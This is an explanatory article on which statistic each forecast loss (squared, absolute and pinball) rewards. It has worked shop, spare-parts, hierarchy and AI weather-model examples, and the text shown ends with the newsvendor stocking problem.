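# Choosing a loss for point forecasts: what MSE, MAE, MAPE, SMAPE and pinball loss each estimate

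## Why a point forecast needs a stated target

A point forecast is a single number given as the forecast of an uncertain quantity, such as 340 visitors tomorrow or 2.1 per cent growth next year. People judge it afterwards with a loss, a rule that turns the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Five common losses are mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE), mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), its variant SMAPE, and the pinball loss. Each loss has its own best forecast, and these can be different numbers for the same uncertain quantity. Choosing a loss therefore also determines what the forecast should estimate, though people often treat the losses as interchangeable measures of error.

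### One number out of a whole distribution

Suppose a shop sells one product, and tomorrow's demand is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 units. The shop's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns to every possible outcome, here one sixth each. The outcome is y, the point forecast is x and the distribution is F, so F(3), the probability that demand is 3 or less, is one half.

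No single number can replace F. A forecast of 3.5 could come from this shop, from one that sells 3 or 4 units every day, or from one that sells either 1 or 6. A manager with four units on the shelf can calculate the chance of running short from F (one third), but not from 3.5. For reasons like this, Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2010) that forecasts should be probability distributions. He also accepted that people still need a single number for decisions, markets and reporting rules, or expect one out of habit.

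The forecaster then has to choose which feature of F to report. That feature is the target statistic. The literature calls it a functional, because it takes in a whole distribution and returns a number, or sometimes a range of numbers. For the shop:

- The mean is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, the average demand over many such days. Demand on any actual day never equals it.
- A median is a number with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Every number from 3 to 4 qualifies.
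- A quantile at level τ, where τ lies between 0 and 1, is a number x such that the probability of an outcome below x is at most τ and the probability of an outcome at or below x is at least τ. At τ = 0.75 the shop's quantile is 5, and at τ = 0.9 it is 6. The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5.

The mean falls inside the range of medians here only because the distribution is symmetric. If the largest possible order were 12 units instead of 6, the mean would rise to 4.5, but the medians would still run from 3 to 4.

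### Expected loss and the optimal point forecast

Write L(x, y) for the loss when the forecast is x and the outcome turns out to be y. The forecaster does not yet know y, but can average the loss over everything y might be, weighting each outcome by its probability. That average is the expected loss, and for the shop it is

E[L(x, y)] = (1/6) · [L(x, 1) + L(x, 2) + … + L(x, 6)].

The optimal point forecast is the x that minimizes the expected loss, which decision theorists call the Bayes rule. To find it for any loss, we fix F, write the expected loss as a function of x alone, and look for the minimum. We set the derivative to zero where the function is smooth, and compare slopes or values on either side of any corners or jumps.

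The same recipe works for losses outside the five. Suppose the penalty is 0 when the forecast lands within one unit of demand and 1 when it does not. The expected loss is then the probability of a miss. A forecast of 3 covers demands of 2, 3 and 4, so it misses half the time. That is the lowest achievable expected loss, and forecasts of 2, 4 and 5 achieve it too. The mean, 3.5, covers only 3 and 4 and misses two times in three. In general, as Gneiting notes, the best forecast under such a loss is the midpoint of the interval of the allowed width that holds the most probability. A manager who pays a bonus for every forecast "within one unit" is rewarding forecasts of that midpoint, though few managers would ask for it by name.

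### Consistency and elicitability

The recipe starts with a loss and produces a number, but someone commissioning forecasts usually knows which number they want, such as the mean, and needs a loss that rewards forecasting it.

A loss L is consistent for a statistic T if, for every distribution F under consideration, no forecast has a lower expected loss than T(F), that is, E[L(t, y)] ≤ E[L(x, y)] for every t in T(F) and every x. It is strictly consistent if, in addition, no forecast outside T(F) attains the minimum. Strictness matters because a loss that is always zero is consistent for every statistic, yet it can't tell one forecast from another. When a statistic has several values, as the median can, the condition must hold for each of them. Under the hit-or-miss loss above, 3 is an optimal forecast for the shop and also a median. But 3.5 is also a median and has a higher expected loss,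 so the loss is not consistent for the median.

Gneiting states the link between the two directions as a duality: a loss is consistent for a statistic exactly when that statistic is an optimal point forecast under the loss, whatever the distribution. The proof is immediate from the definitions, yet he remarks that few people seem to appreciate the result. Its practical content is that there are two good ways to instruct a forecaster. One can announce the loss in advance and let the forecaster work out the best number, or one can name the statistic and then score the answers with a loss that is consistent for it. (Naming the statistic still leaves some choice, since whole families of losses can share a target.)

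In a 1985 work on checking forecasts, Murphy and Daan supposed that a forecaster receives a "directive" such as "forecast the mean", and they called a measure "consistent" if it fits the directive. Osband developed the general theory of which statistics a loss can elicit from a forecaster in the same year, in work that Gneiting calls fundamental yet unpublished. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham supplied the term "elicitable" for such statistics in 2008.

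A mismatch between directive and loss gives forecasters an incentive to ignore the directive. In the tutorial for `scores`, a Python package for evaluating forecasts, the directive is to predict mean rainfall. If forecasts are scored by absolute error, a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than the mean.

A statistic is elicitable if a strictly consistent loss exists for it, so that forecasts of it can be compared by average loss. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, but some familiar statistics are not. Osband found a simple test, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a short proof. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them must have that value too, because the expected loss under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected losses, and a forecast that minimises both also minimises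 their mixture. Variance fails this test. Sales have variance 0 at a shop certain to sell 1 unit and at a shop certain to sell 6, but if a coin toss decides between the two shops, the variance is 6.25. No loss applied to a single reported number can make the variance the best answer in all three cases.

Banks have long measured risk by value at risk, which is a quantile and therefore elicitable. Around 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was considering a move to expected shortfall, roughly the average financial loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting had shown that expected shortfall is not elicitable, and Ziegel points out that competing forecasts of it therefore can't be ranked directly by their average forecast loss. Later work partly solved this by scoring several statistics jointly, such as the variance with the mean.

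Heinrich showed in 2014 that no loss is strictly consistent for the mode, the single most probable value, across continuous distributions with a single highest peak. Gneiting had left the question open in 2010. The optimal forecast under the hit-or-miss loss only approaches the mode as the allowed error shrinks towards zero.

### What people report when nobody names the target

Many requests for forecasts name neither a loss nor a statistic. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) criticised economic surveys for requesting a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some respondents may give a mean, others a median or a mode, and those more worried about one kind of error than the other may give some other quantile. Engelberg and colleagues compared the point predictions and probabilities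 that a panel of US economists gave in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

Most surveys collect only a single number, so the target has to be inferred from forecasts and outcomes. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, tested nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve question about respondents' earnings four months ahead. They rejected the answers as rational forecasts of the mean or the median, but not of the mode, so people seem to have named the figure they thought most likely. In a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller, people with the right incentives reported modes and medians accurately but had trouble with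 means. The Federal Reserve staff's own forecasts of US GDP, known as the Greenbook, appear to report a different statistic from the survey answers, because the data were compatible with the mean but not with the median or the mode.

The Greenbook result is less settled than it looks. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, studied the same series with a method that lets the target shift with circumstances, and found that the staff tended to exaggerate when they expected extreme growth. Failing to reject the mean is also weaker than finding positive evidence for it, and Dimitriadis and colleagues considered only the mean, the median, the mode and blends of them. If every distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, and no method can tell them apart, however much data it has. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the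 forecaster's loss can't be identified even in principle, because different losses can lead to identical forecasts.

Evaluation can go badly wrong when a point forecast has no stated target. In a simulation by Gneiting, absolute error ranked a forecaster who knew the process behind the data below one who gave the same tiny number every day. It is much easier to state the target at the outset, as the Bank of England's Inflation Report has done by giving the mean, median and mode of its growth and inflation forecasts as separate figures.

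### Training loss, evaluation measure and the user's cost

The word "loss" also covers three different jobs, and forecasting projects often run them together.

A model's parameters are fitted to minimise the training loss on past data, so the loss determines which statistic the model learns to produce. In *Deep Huber quantile regression networks*, Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to forecast an unusual statistic of house prices, one that includes quantiles as a limiting case, by using a loss consistent for that statistic. In practice, modellers often add a penalty for complicated models to the average loss, as Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) describe in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries.

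The evaluation measure is the average loss, or a figure derived from it, that people use to judge finished forecasts. It should be computed on outcomes the model did not see in training, because a model's score on its own training data usually overstates its accuracy. Fissler and colleagues use "loss function" for learning and "scoring function" for evaluation, even where the formula is the same. Researchers often use several measures at once. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that summarised performance by an average loss. Squared error appeared in 21 of them, absolute error in 10, absolute percentage error in 8 and other losses in 4, so some papers used more than one. In general, one set of forecasts cannot be optimal under all of these losses.

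The user's cost is the money or harm that follows from acting on the forecast, and it may look nothing like either formula. Suppose the shop needs a delivery van to sell anything that day, can hire one for a fee equal to the takings on 4 units, and does so only when the forecast is above 4. If demand turns out to be 2, forecasts of 5 and 6 both lead to the hire and lose the value of 2 units. The shopkeeper loses the same amount either way, although the squared errors are 9 and 16. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) show in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that every loss consistent for the mean is a weighted mixture of threshold costs like this one, with the weights showing how much each threshold counts.

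*Metrics and scoring*, in the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives similar advice. It separates predicting from deciding, and recommends choosing the statistic to forecast based on the forecast's purpose, then using one strictly consistent loss for that statistic in both training and evaluation. This is a sound default, because when a model is trained on one loss and ranked by another, a bad score can mean either that its forecasts are poor or that it was trained to estimate a different statistic, and the score alone doesn't show which.

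### The five losses and their units

A measure is scale-dependent if its value changes with the units or the size of the series. Suppose the shop forecasts 3 units on a day when it sells 6. The absolute error is 3, the squared error is 9 and the percentage error is 50 per cent. If the shop counts in boxes of six instead, the forecast is half a box and the outcome is one box. The absolute error drops to 0.5 and the squared error to 0.25, while the percentage error stays at 50 per cent.

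This is harmless for a single series, because under all five losses a change of units rescales the optimal forecast along with the data, so the shop would order the same stock either way. It matters when someone averages errors over a product that sells 3 a day and another that sells 3,000.

The table gives each loss for one forecast and one outcome; the measure is the average over all cases.

| Loss | Formula for one forecast | Units |
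|---|---|---|
| Squared error (MSE) | (x − y)² | the outcome's units, squared |
| Absolute error (MAE) | ∣x − y∣ | the outcome's units |
| Pinball loss at level τ | τ(y − x) if y ≥ x; (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x | the outcome's units |
| Absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 100 · ∣x − y∣ / ∣y∣ | none (per cent) |
| Symmetric absolute percentage error (SMAPE) | 200 · ∣x − y∣ / (∣x∣ + ∣y∣) | none (per cent) |

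## Squared error and absolute error: the mean and the median

Squared error and absolute error differ only in how they penalise the gap between the forecast and the outcome, but the best forecast is the mean of the distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. The mean and median overlap for the shop but not for a product that sells once a week, so a manager who switches from MSE to MAE for that product can end up with a forecast of zero.

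### Squared error and the mean

Let Y stand for tomorrow's demand before anyone knows it. Multiplying out the square gives

E(x − Y)² = x² − 2x·E(Y) + E(Y²).

The last term does not contain x, so the derivative with respect to x is 2x − 2E(Y). It is zero at x = E(Y), the mean. The expected loss is a parabola that opens upwards, so this is its only minimum.

Rearranging the same expression shows what a wrong forecast costs:

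E(x − Y)² = Var(Y) + (x − E(Y))².

The expected loss is the variance, which no forecast can reduce, plus the squared distance from the forecast to the mean. For the shop, the variance is 35/12, so a forecast of 3.5, the mean, has an expected loss of about 2.92. Forecasts of 3 and 4 both have an expected loss of 3.17, and a forecast of 5 has an expected loss of 5.17. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected loss, so squared error can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one, even when the mean exists.

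### Absolute error and the median

The absolute error has a corner where the forecast equals the outcome, so it is easier to ask what happens when the forecaster raises x by a small amount h. The error grows by h for every outcome at or below x, and it shrinks by h for every outcome above x. Outcomes at or below x have probability F(x) and the others have probability 1 − F(x), so the expected loss changes by

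h·F(x) − h·(1 − F(x)) = h·(2F(x) − 1).

The slope of E|x − Y| is therefore 2F(x) − 1. Raising the forecast x reduces the expected error while F(x) is below one half and increases it once F(x) is above one half. The minimum is where F passes through one half, which is the definition of a median.

For the shop, F equals 1/3 between 2 and 3, so the expected absolute error has a slope of −1/3 there. The slope is zero between 3 and 4, and +1/3 between 4 and 5. The expected absolute error therefore falls from 1.83 at a forecast of 2 to 1.5 at 3, stays at 1.5 until 4, and rises to 1.83 at 5. Every forecast from 3 to 4 minimizes the expected MAE, whereas only 3.5 minimizes the expected MSE.

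The slope of the absolute error depends only on which side of the forecast the outcome falls, not on how far away it is. If shortfalls are penalized more than surpluses, the balance point moves from one half to another quantile level, and the loss becomes the pinball loss.

### When the two targets agree

In a symmetric distribution, the mean and a median are both at the centre, so forecasters who can rely on symmetry need not worry about which of the two they are reporting. Granger showed in 1969 that if the distribution is also continuous with a single peak, the centre is the best forecast under any loss that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it.

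When the distribution of outcomes is symmetric, MSE and MAE target the same centre, but the choice between them still matters because forecasters have to estimate that centre from limited data. Hodson (2022), of the US Geological Survey, argues that neither RMSE (the square root of MSE) nor MAE is inherently better. RMSE is optimal when errors follow a normal distribution, and MAE when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The logarithm of the normal density falls with the square of the error, and that of the Laplace density with its absolute size, so minimising the matching loss gives the forecast that makes the data most probable. Both distributions are symmetric, so Hodson's argument is about how precisely a model estimates the shared centre. It doesn't help with a skewed series, where the two losses have different targets.

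Skew is common in sales, prices and rainfall, which can't fall below zero but can rise a long way. If the shop's largest order is 12 units instead of 6, the mean rises to 4.5 and the medians stay the same. A forecast of 4.5 then has an expected squared error of 12.92, against 13.92 for a forecast of 3.5. The forecast of 3.5 has the lower expected absolute error, at 2.50 against 2.67.

In a simulation by Gneiting, absolute error ranked an informed forecaster below a naive one because the informed forecaster reported the mean rather than the median. The quantity was a volatile asset value, generated as the square of a normal variable whose variance changes from day to day. Each day's distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster reported the true mean and had an MAE of 0.97, while a rival who always forecast 0.05 had an MAE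 of 0.96. The informed forecaster's mean squared error was much lower, at 5.07 against 7.61. Reporting the median would have given her an MAE of 0.86, which also beats the rival's.

### Outliers and the square root

Practitioners often say that MSE is sensitive to outliers and MAE is robust. This difference follows from their targets, since MSE estimates the mean, which depends on the size of every value, and MAE estimates the median, which depends only on their order.

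*Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example in which one unusual month reverses the ranking of two forecasters under MSE but not under MAE. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecaster predicts 11 every month and is always off by 1. The other follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low. The second forecaster is better on both measures, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10 and the forecasts stay the same, the second forecaster still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8) but now has the higher MSE (11.25 against 9).

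The best constant forecasts for the same ten months change in a similar way. The mean rises from 11 to 12 when the 10 becomes a 20, and would rise to 30 if the 10 became 200. The median would be 12 in either case. The chapter recommends looking at large errors and, if they are unimportant, removing them or changing to an absolute measure. That is reasonable if the 200 is a typing mistake. But if it is a real order, changing to MAE makes the median the target, which big orders barely affect, and a business that earns much of its income from big orders probably wants the mean.

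MSE is in squared units, such as squared dollars, which few people can interpret. Most analysts therefore take the square root and report RMSE, which is in the units of the data. Because the square root is an increasing function, the mean is still the best forecast, and a method with a lower MSE than another on a set of forecasts also has a lower RMSE on that set.

This holds only if the analyst takes the root once, after averaging over all the forecasts. Taking the root of each squared error before averaging gives |x − y|, so the measure becomes MAE. Averaging the RMSEs of several products can also change a ranking. Suppose method A has MSEs of 1 and 49 on two products and method B has 20.25 on both. B has the lower average MSE (20.25 against 25), but A has the lower average RMSE (4 against 4.5).

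### Products that rarely sell

The gap between the mean and the median matters most for small counts. The Poisson distribution is the usual starting model for counts of independent events, such as customers who each buy one unit. If a product's daily demand is Poisson with mean 0.4, the probability of selling nothing is 67 per cent, so the median is 0. The expected absolute error is 0.40 for a forecast of 0 and 0.54 for a forecast of 0.4. The expected squared error is 0.56 for a forecast of 0 and 0.40 for a forecast of 0.4. The median is 0 for every Poisson mean below about 0.69, so for any such product, forecasting zero sales every day minimises the expected absolute error.

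Demand for spare parts is the classic example of an intermittent series, one with many zeros. *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways of forecasting such series. Exponential smoothing takes a running average that gives recent periods more weight. Croston's method separately smooths the size of the non-zero demands and the interval between them, then divides size by interval. The third method always forecasts zero, which is useless for managing stock. Prestwich and colleagues took it as an axiom that a sensible measure must rank Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the zero forecast last.

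They simulated 100,000 periods in which demand occurred with probability 0.2 and was almost always a single unit. The MAE was 0.20 for the zero forecast and 0.32 for both Croston's method and smoothing. MSE ranked the methods in the expected order, with 0.163 for Croston's method, 0.169 for smoothing and 0.202 for the zero forecast. When they raised the probability of demand to one half, all three methods had an MAE of 0.50, because every number from 0 to 1 is then essentially a median. This is much like the flat stretch between 3 and 4 in the shop example. On real spare parts from an Irish company, the absolute errors of the zero forecast were 0.62 times those of a benchmark that repeats last month's demand, while the best ratio for Croston's method was 0.97. Prestwich and colleagues concluded that almost all known error measures rank forecasters incorrectly on some intermittent series.

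Kolassa, a forecasting researcher at the software company SAP, explains the same effect differently. In slides for a talk, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa (2016) starts from the theorem that the median minimises expected absolute error and concludes that tuning a method by MAE on skewed data will produce biased forecasts. On this view, MAE worked correctly in the simulation. With demand in one period out of five, the median is zero, and MAE correctly scored zero as the median, but the stockroom needed a different quantity. The abstract of the journal article, Kolassa (2016), *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, calls MAE and its scaled relatives "inherently unsuitable for count data".

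Kolassa's explanation is the better one, and the figures from the 2014 paper support it. Prestwich and colleagues proposed replacing each outcome in the error formula with an estimate of the underlying mean demand. For squared error this changes little, because expected squared error is the variance of the demand plus the squared distance from the forecast to the mean. In the simulation with probability 0.2, the ordinary MSE exceeds the mean-based version by about 0.161 for all three methods, which is roughly the variance of the demand. The ordinary MSE therefore ranks methods by their distance from the mean without requiring an estimate of that mean, which is difficult to obtain from real data.

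Prestwich and colleagues found a case where MSE broke their axiom. They simulated demand that comes in streaks, so that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, and smoothing had a lower MSE than Croston's method (0.245 against 0.264). MSE seems to have ranked the two methods correctly. Demand was 0 or 1 equally often, so a constant forecast of the long-run mean would have had an MSE of 0.25, and smoothing did better because it partly followed the streaks. The axiom rules out this result because it fixes the better method before anyone has looked at the series.

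Kolassa recommends MSE or RMSE for point forecasts of counts, and advises people who must report MAE to report the bias as well. Even a correct forecast of the mean doesn't show how spread out the counts are. A Poisson distribution with mean 0.4 and a more spread-out count distribution with the same mean both have a median of 0, so the best forecast for both is 0.4 under squared error and 0 under absolute error. But the chance of selling more than three units is 0.08 per cent under the Poisson distribution and 2.6 per cent under the other. The right amount of safety stock depends on that difference, so Kolassa would rather have companies forecast the whole distribution.

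### Adding forecasts up

A retail chain needs forecasts for each product in each store, for the warehouse that supplies a region and for the whole brand. Forecasters call such a set coherent if the lower-level forecasts add up to the higher-level ones. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, whether or not the stores' sales move together, so forecasts of means are automatically coherent. The median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians, so forecasts of medians may not be coherent.

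Suppose a chain has ten stores in a region, and their demands for a product are independent and Poisson, each with mean 0.4. Under MAE, the best forecast for each store is 0, so the store forecasts add up to 0. Demand for the region is Poisson with mean 4 and median 4, so its best forecast is 4. If the chain makes the forecasts agree by forecasting 0 for the region, the region's expected absolute error rises from 1.56 to 4. If it forecasts 0.4 for each store instead, each store's expected absolute error rises from 0.40 to 0.54. Under squared error, the best forecasts are 0.4 for each store and 4 for the region, which already agree.

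Kolassa's commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) has a similar example with continuous demand. Two products each have a skewed gamma distribution with mean 2 and median 1.678. The sum of the medians is 3.356 whatever the relation between the products, but the median of the total depends on it:

| Relation between the two products | Sum of the medians | Median of the total | Mean of the total |
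|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation (−0.66) | 3.356 | 3.828 | 4 |
| No correlation | 3.356 | 3.672 | 4 |
| Positive correlation (0.78) | 3.356 | 3.420 | 4 |

The discrepancy is largest when the products offset each other, because the total is then less skewed and its median is closer to its mean. When the products are strongly positively correlated, their good days usually coincide, and the total keeps more of the original skew.

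Much research on hierarchical forecasting starts with separate forecasts for every level and then adjusts them until they add up, or are "coherent". Coherence normally conflicts with minimising MAE. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* recommends RMSE for coherent forecasts and allows MAE only if the distributions are symmetric, which daily sales of one product in one store are not. MAPE conflicts with coherence too. Forecasters can minimise MAPE subject to the condition that the forecasts add up, but the commentary describes wanting to do so as a sign of confusion about one's goals. It recommends forecasting the joint distribution of all the series instead and deriving whatever single numbers people need from that.

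Planners need coherent numbers because a warehouse can't ship stock that isn't in the stores' plans. This is a reason to forecast means, but not to score them with MAE.

### Other losses with the same targets

Squared error is one of a whole family of losses whose best forecast is the mean. Choose any convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, and define

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)·(y − x).

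This is a Bregman loss. It measures how far the graph of φ at y lies above the straight line that touches the graph at x, so it is never negative. Averaging it over the outcomes shows why the mean is optimal. Write μ for E(Y). The expected loss of a forecast x minus the expected loss of the forecast μ is

φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)·(μ − x),

which is L(x, μ), the loss the forecaster would suffer if the outcome were exactly the mean. It can't be negative, and if φ is strictly convex it is zero only at x = μ. Savage proved the converse in 1971. Under mild smoothness conditions, every loss that is consistent for the mean has this form.

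Three choices of φ give losses in regular use:

- φ(x) = x² gives squared error, (x − y)².
- φ(x) = −log x gives QLIKE, y/x − log(y/x) − 1. Economists use it for forecasts of volatility, the variance of financial returns.
- φ(x) = x·log x − x gives y·log(y/x) − y + x, which is half the Poisson deviance. Minimising it is the same as fitting a Poisson model by maximum likelihood.

Patton put all three into a family with one parameter, b. Up to constant factors, b = 2 gives squared error, b = 1 gives the Poisson form and b = 0 gives QLIKE. Multiplying both the data and the forecasts by c multiplies the loss by cᵇ, so QLIKE does not depend on the units.

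The members of the family penalize individual errors very differently. *Unbiased Test Error Estimation in the Poisson Means Problem* (2022) compares a forecast of 2 when the outcome is 1 with a forecast of 502 when the outcome is 501. The squared error is 1 both times. The Poisson loss is about 0.307 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, because the variance in a Poisson model grows with the mean, so a one-unit miss around 500 is trivial. The Poisson loss is also useful for slow-selling products, because the penalty for a single sale grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A forecast of zero therefore scores well only if the product never sells.

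*Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a loss in this family can penalize errors on one side more than the other and still have the mean as its target. Savage showed that squared error is the only symmetric member. For the shop, the expected QLIKE is 0.169 at a forecast of 3 and 0.165 at a forecast of 4, so a forecast half a unit too low has a higher expected loss than one half a unit too high, but the minimum is still at the mean, 3.5.

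The median has a family as well. Choose any increasing function g and define

L(x, y) = ½·|g(x) − g(y)|.

These are the generalised piecewise linear losses with τ = ½. With g(x) = x the loss is half the absolute error, which has the same best forecasts as the absolute error. With g(x) = log x it is half the absolute difference between the logarithms. The median is optimal for all of them because an increasing function keeps outcomes in the same order, so half the transformed outcomes still lie below the transformed median. Gneiting credits Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) with proving that, again under smoothness conditions, no other losses are consistent for the median.

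The table gives the shop's expected loss under five of these formulas.

| Forecast | Squared error | QLIKE | Half the Poisson deviance | Absolute error | Absolute error of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.17 | 0.169 | 0.492 | 1.50 | 0.499 |
| 3.5 | 2.92 | 0.156 | 0.453 | 1.50 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 0.165 | 0.485 | 1.50 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 0.213 | 0.704 | 1.83 | 0.574 |

According to Kolassa's commentary on hierarchies, only squared error and measures built from weighted sums of squared errors have best forecasts that add up across a hierarchy. That is slightly too strict, since the best forecasts under QLIKE and the Poisson deviance are also means and therefore add up too. Among losses whose best forecast is the mean, Patton and Sheppard recommend QLIKE for volatility because statistical tests based on it are better at detecting a real difference between two forecasters.

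Transforming the data can change what the forecast estimates, unlike choosing another loss in the same family. Analysts often fit a model to the logarithm of sales by squared error and then convert the forecast back to units. The converted forecast is the median, which minimises MAE, only if the distribution is symmetric on the log scale. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes it as the median, and the software lets users request the forecast that minimises MSE instead. For the shop, the mean of the logarithms converts back to 2.99, just outside the range of medians and half a unit below the mean. A chain that adds up such forecasts across hundreds of products will underestimate its total sales.

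Huber loss equals ½(x − y)² for errors up to a chosen size a and a|x − y| − ½a² for larger ones. Its best forecast lies between the median and the mean (Taggart, 2022, *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*). The Australian Bureau of Meteorology chose it for daily maximum temperatures, with a set to 3°C, because the public seemed to forgive one-degree errors and to regard a nine-degree error as hardly worse than an eight-degree one.

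### A mean that looks wrong: smooth weather maps

The shop's best forecast under MSE, 3.5 units, never occurs. Weather forecasting has the same problem. Since 2023, machine-learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have matched or beaten the best physics-based systems on standard scores. Most developers trained them on squared error, and the models' maps for several days ahead are blurred, with storms that are too weak.

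Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second at one of two towns, each equally likely. The mean forecast is an increase of 10 at both towns, which can't happen but minimises the expected squared error. Its squared errors total 200 wherever the storm goes. Forecasting the full increase at one town gives a total of 0 if the forecast is right and 800 if it is wrong, an average of 400. The 800 counts the misplaced storm twice, once where it hit and once where it was forecast, which meteorologists call the double penalty. Forecasting no storm also gives a total of 400.

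Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, calculate how much blur minimizes squared error. If the outcome and forecast both have mean zero, the outcome has standard deviation 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcome, then the expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is lowest at σ = ρ. When the weather at some scale is predictable only to a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has half the real variability and an expected loss of 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation and the full variability has an expected loss of 1. Small features fade from the forecast map first because they are the first to become unpredictable.

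In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, features less than about 1,250 km across had lost at least a quarter of their energy, a measure of how strongly the weather varies at a given scale, even though the model's grid points are only about 28 km apart. Subich and colleagues retrained the model with a modified loss that penalizes errors in a feature's strength separately from errors in its position, so that weakening an uncertain storm no longer lowers the loss. The retraining took about 26 days on a single graphics processor. Subich and colleagues put the new model's effective resolution at 160 km, but this figure is not quite comparable with the 1,250 km above. The retrained model did not lose energy in the same way, and 160 km is the scale below which it shows more variation than the real atmosphere.

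Both versions of GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian, in September 2022, within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the blur in the original version's forecast made the storm far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the two versions predicted positions equally well, but the original underestimated intensity more the further ahead it forecast.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, found similar evidence when they ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and compared the forecasts with the observed record. Seven of the models were trained on squared error, and their internal designs were very different. One day ahead, nearly all seven matched the real atmosphere's energy at every scale. By day 5 they had lost more than half of the energy at scales of around 500 km, and by day 15 the same was true at around 1,300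 km. Garg and colleagues also prove that, for a perfectly trained model, the missing energy at each scale equals the variance that can't be predicted from the starting conditions. This is the same quantity as the shop's 2.92, calculated separately for each size of weather feature.

The three models trained on other losses kept their small-scale energy, and one of them, NVIDIA's Atlas, had more fine-scale variation than the real atmosphere. Each Atlas forecast is a random draw from the possible futures, so it looks like real weather but includes random details. The compared models also differ in size, data and training schedule, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the loss. The GraphCast experiment is cleaner because the design stayed the same.

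## Pinball loss: quantiles and unequal costs

Squared error and absolute error penalise a forecast that is two units too high as much as one that is two units too low. A shop rarely loses the same amount in both cases, because a missing unit loses a sale while a surplus unit may only take up shelf space. Pinball loss penalises the two directions at different rates, and the forecast that minimises it on average is a quantile.

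### The loss and its minimum

For a level τ between 0 and 1, the pinball loss is

L(x, y) = τ(y − x) if y ≥ x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y < x.

At τ = 0.75, each unit of shortfall adds 0.75 to the loss and each unit of surplus adds 0.25, so the graph of the loss is an asymmetric V.

The derivation follows the one for absolute error, with different weights. Raising x by a small amount h lowers the loss by τh for every outcome above x and raises it by (1 − τ)h for every other outcome, so the expected loss changes by

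h·(1 − τ)·F(x) − h·τ·(1 − F(x)) = h·(F(x) − τ).

The slope of the expected loss is F(x) − τ, so the minimum is where F passes through τ, which is the τ-quantile. At τ = ½, the loss is half the absolute error and the quantile is the median.

For the shop at τ = 0.75, F is 4/6 between 4 and 5 and 5/6 between 5 and 6. The slope of the expected loss, F − τ, is −1/12 on the first interval and +1/12 on the second, so the best forecast is 5. It would still be 5 if the largest order were 12 instead of 6.

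### How much to stock: the newsvendor problem

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, can't reorder during the day, and has worthless paper left in the evening. Let c_u be the cost of each missing unit and c_o the cost of each surplus unit. If the vendor stocks x and demand is y, the day costs c_u(y − x) when stock runs short and c_o(x − y) when it is left over. Dividing both by c_u + c_o gives the pinball loss with

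τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

Dividing by a constant doesn't move the minimum, so the best stock is the quantile at that level.

Suppose the shop buys each unit for 1, sells it for 4 and throws away what is left at closing time. Each unit it is short then costs it 3 in lost profit, and each unsold unit costs it the purchase price of 1, so τ = 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4.

| Stock | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
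|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The best stock level is 5. Stocking the mean, 3.5 (possible if the product comes by weight), costs 38 per cent more, even though it is the best forecast under squared error.

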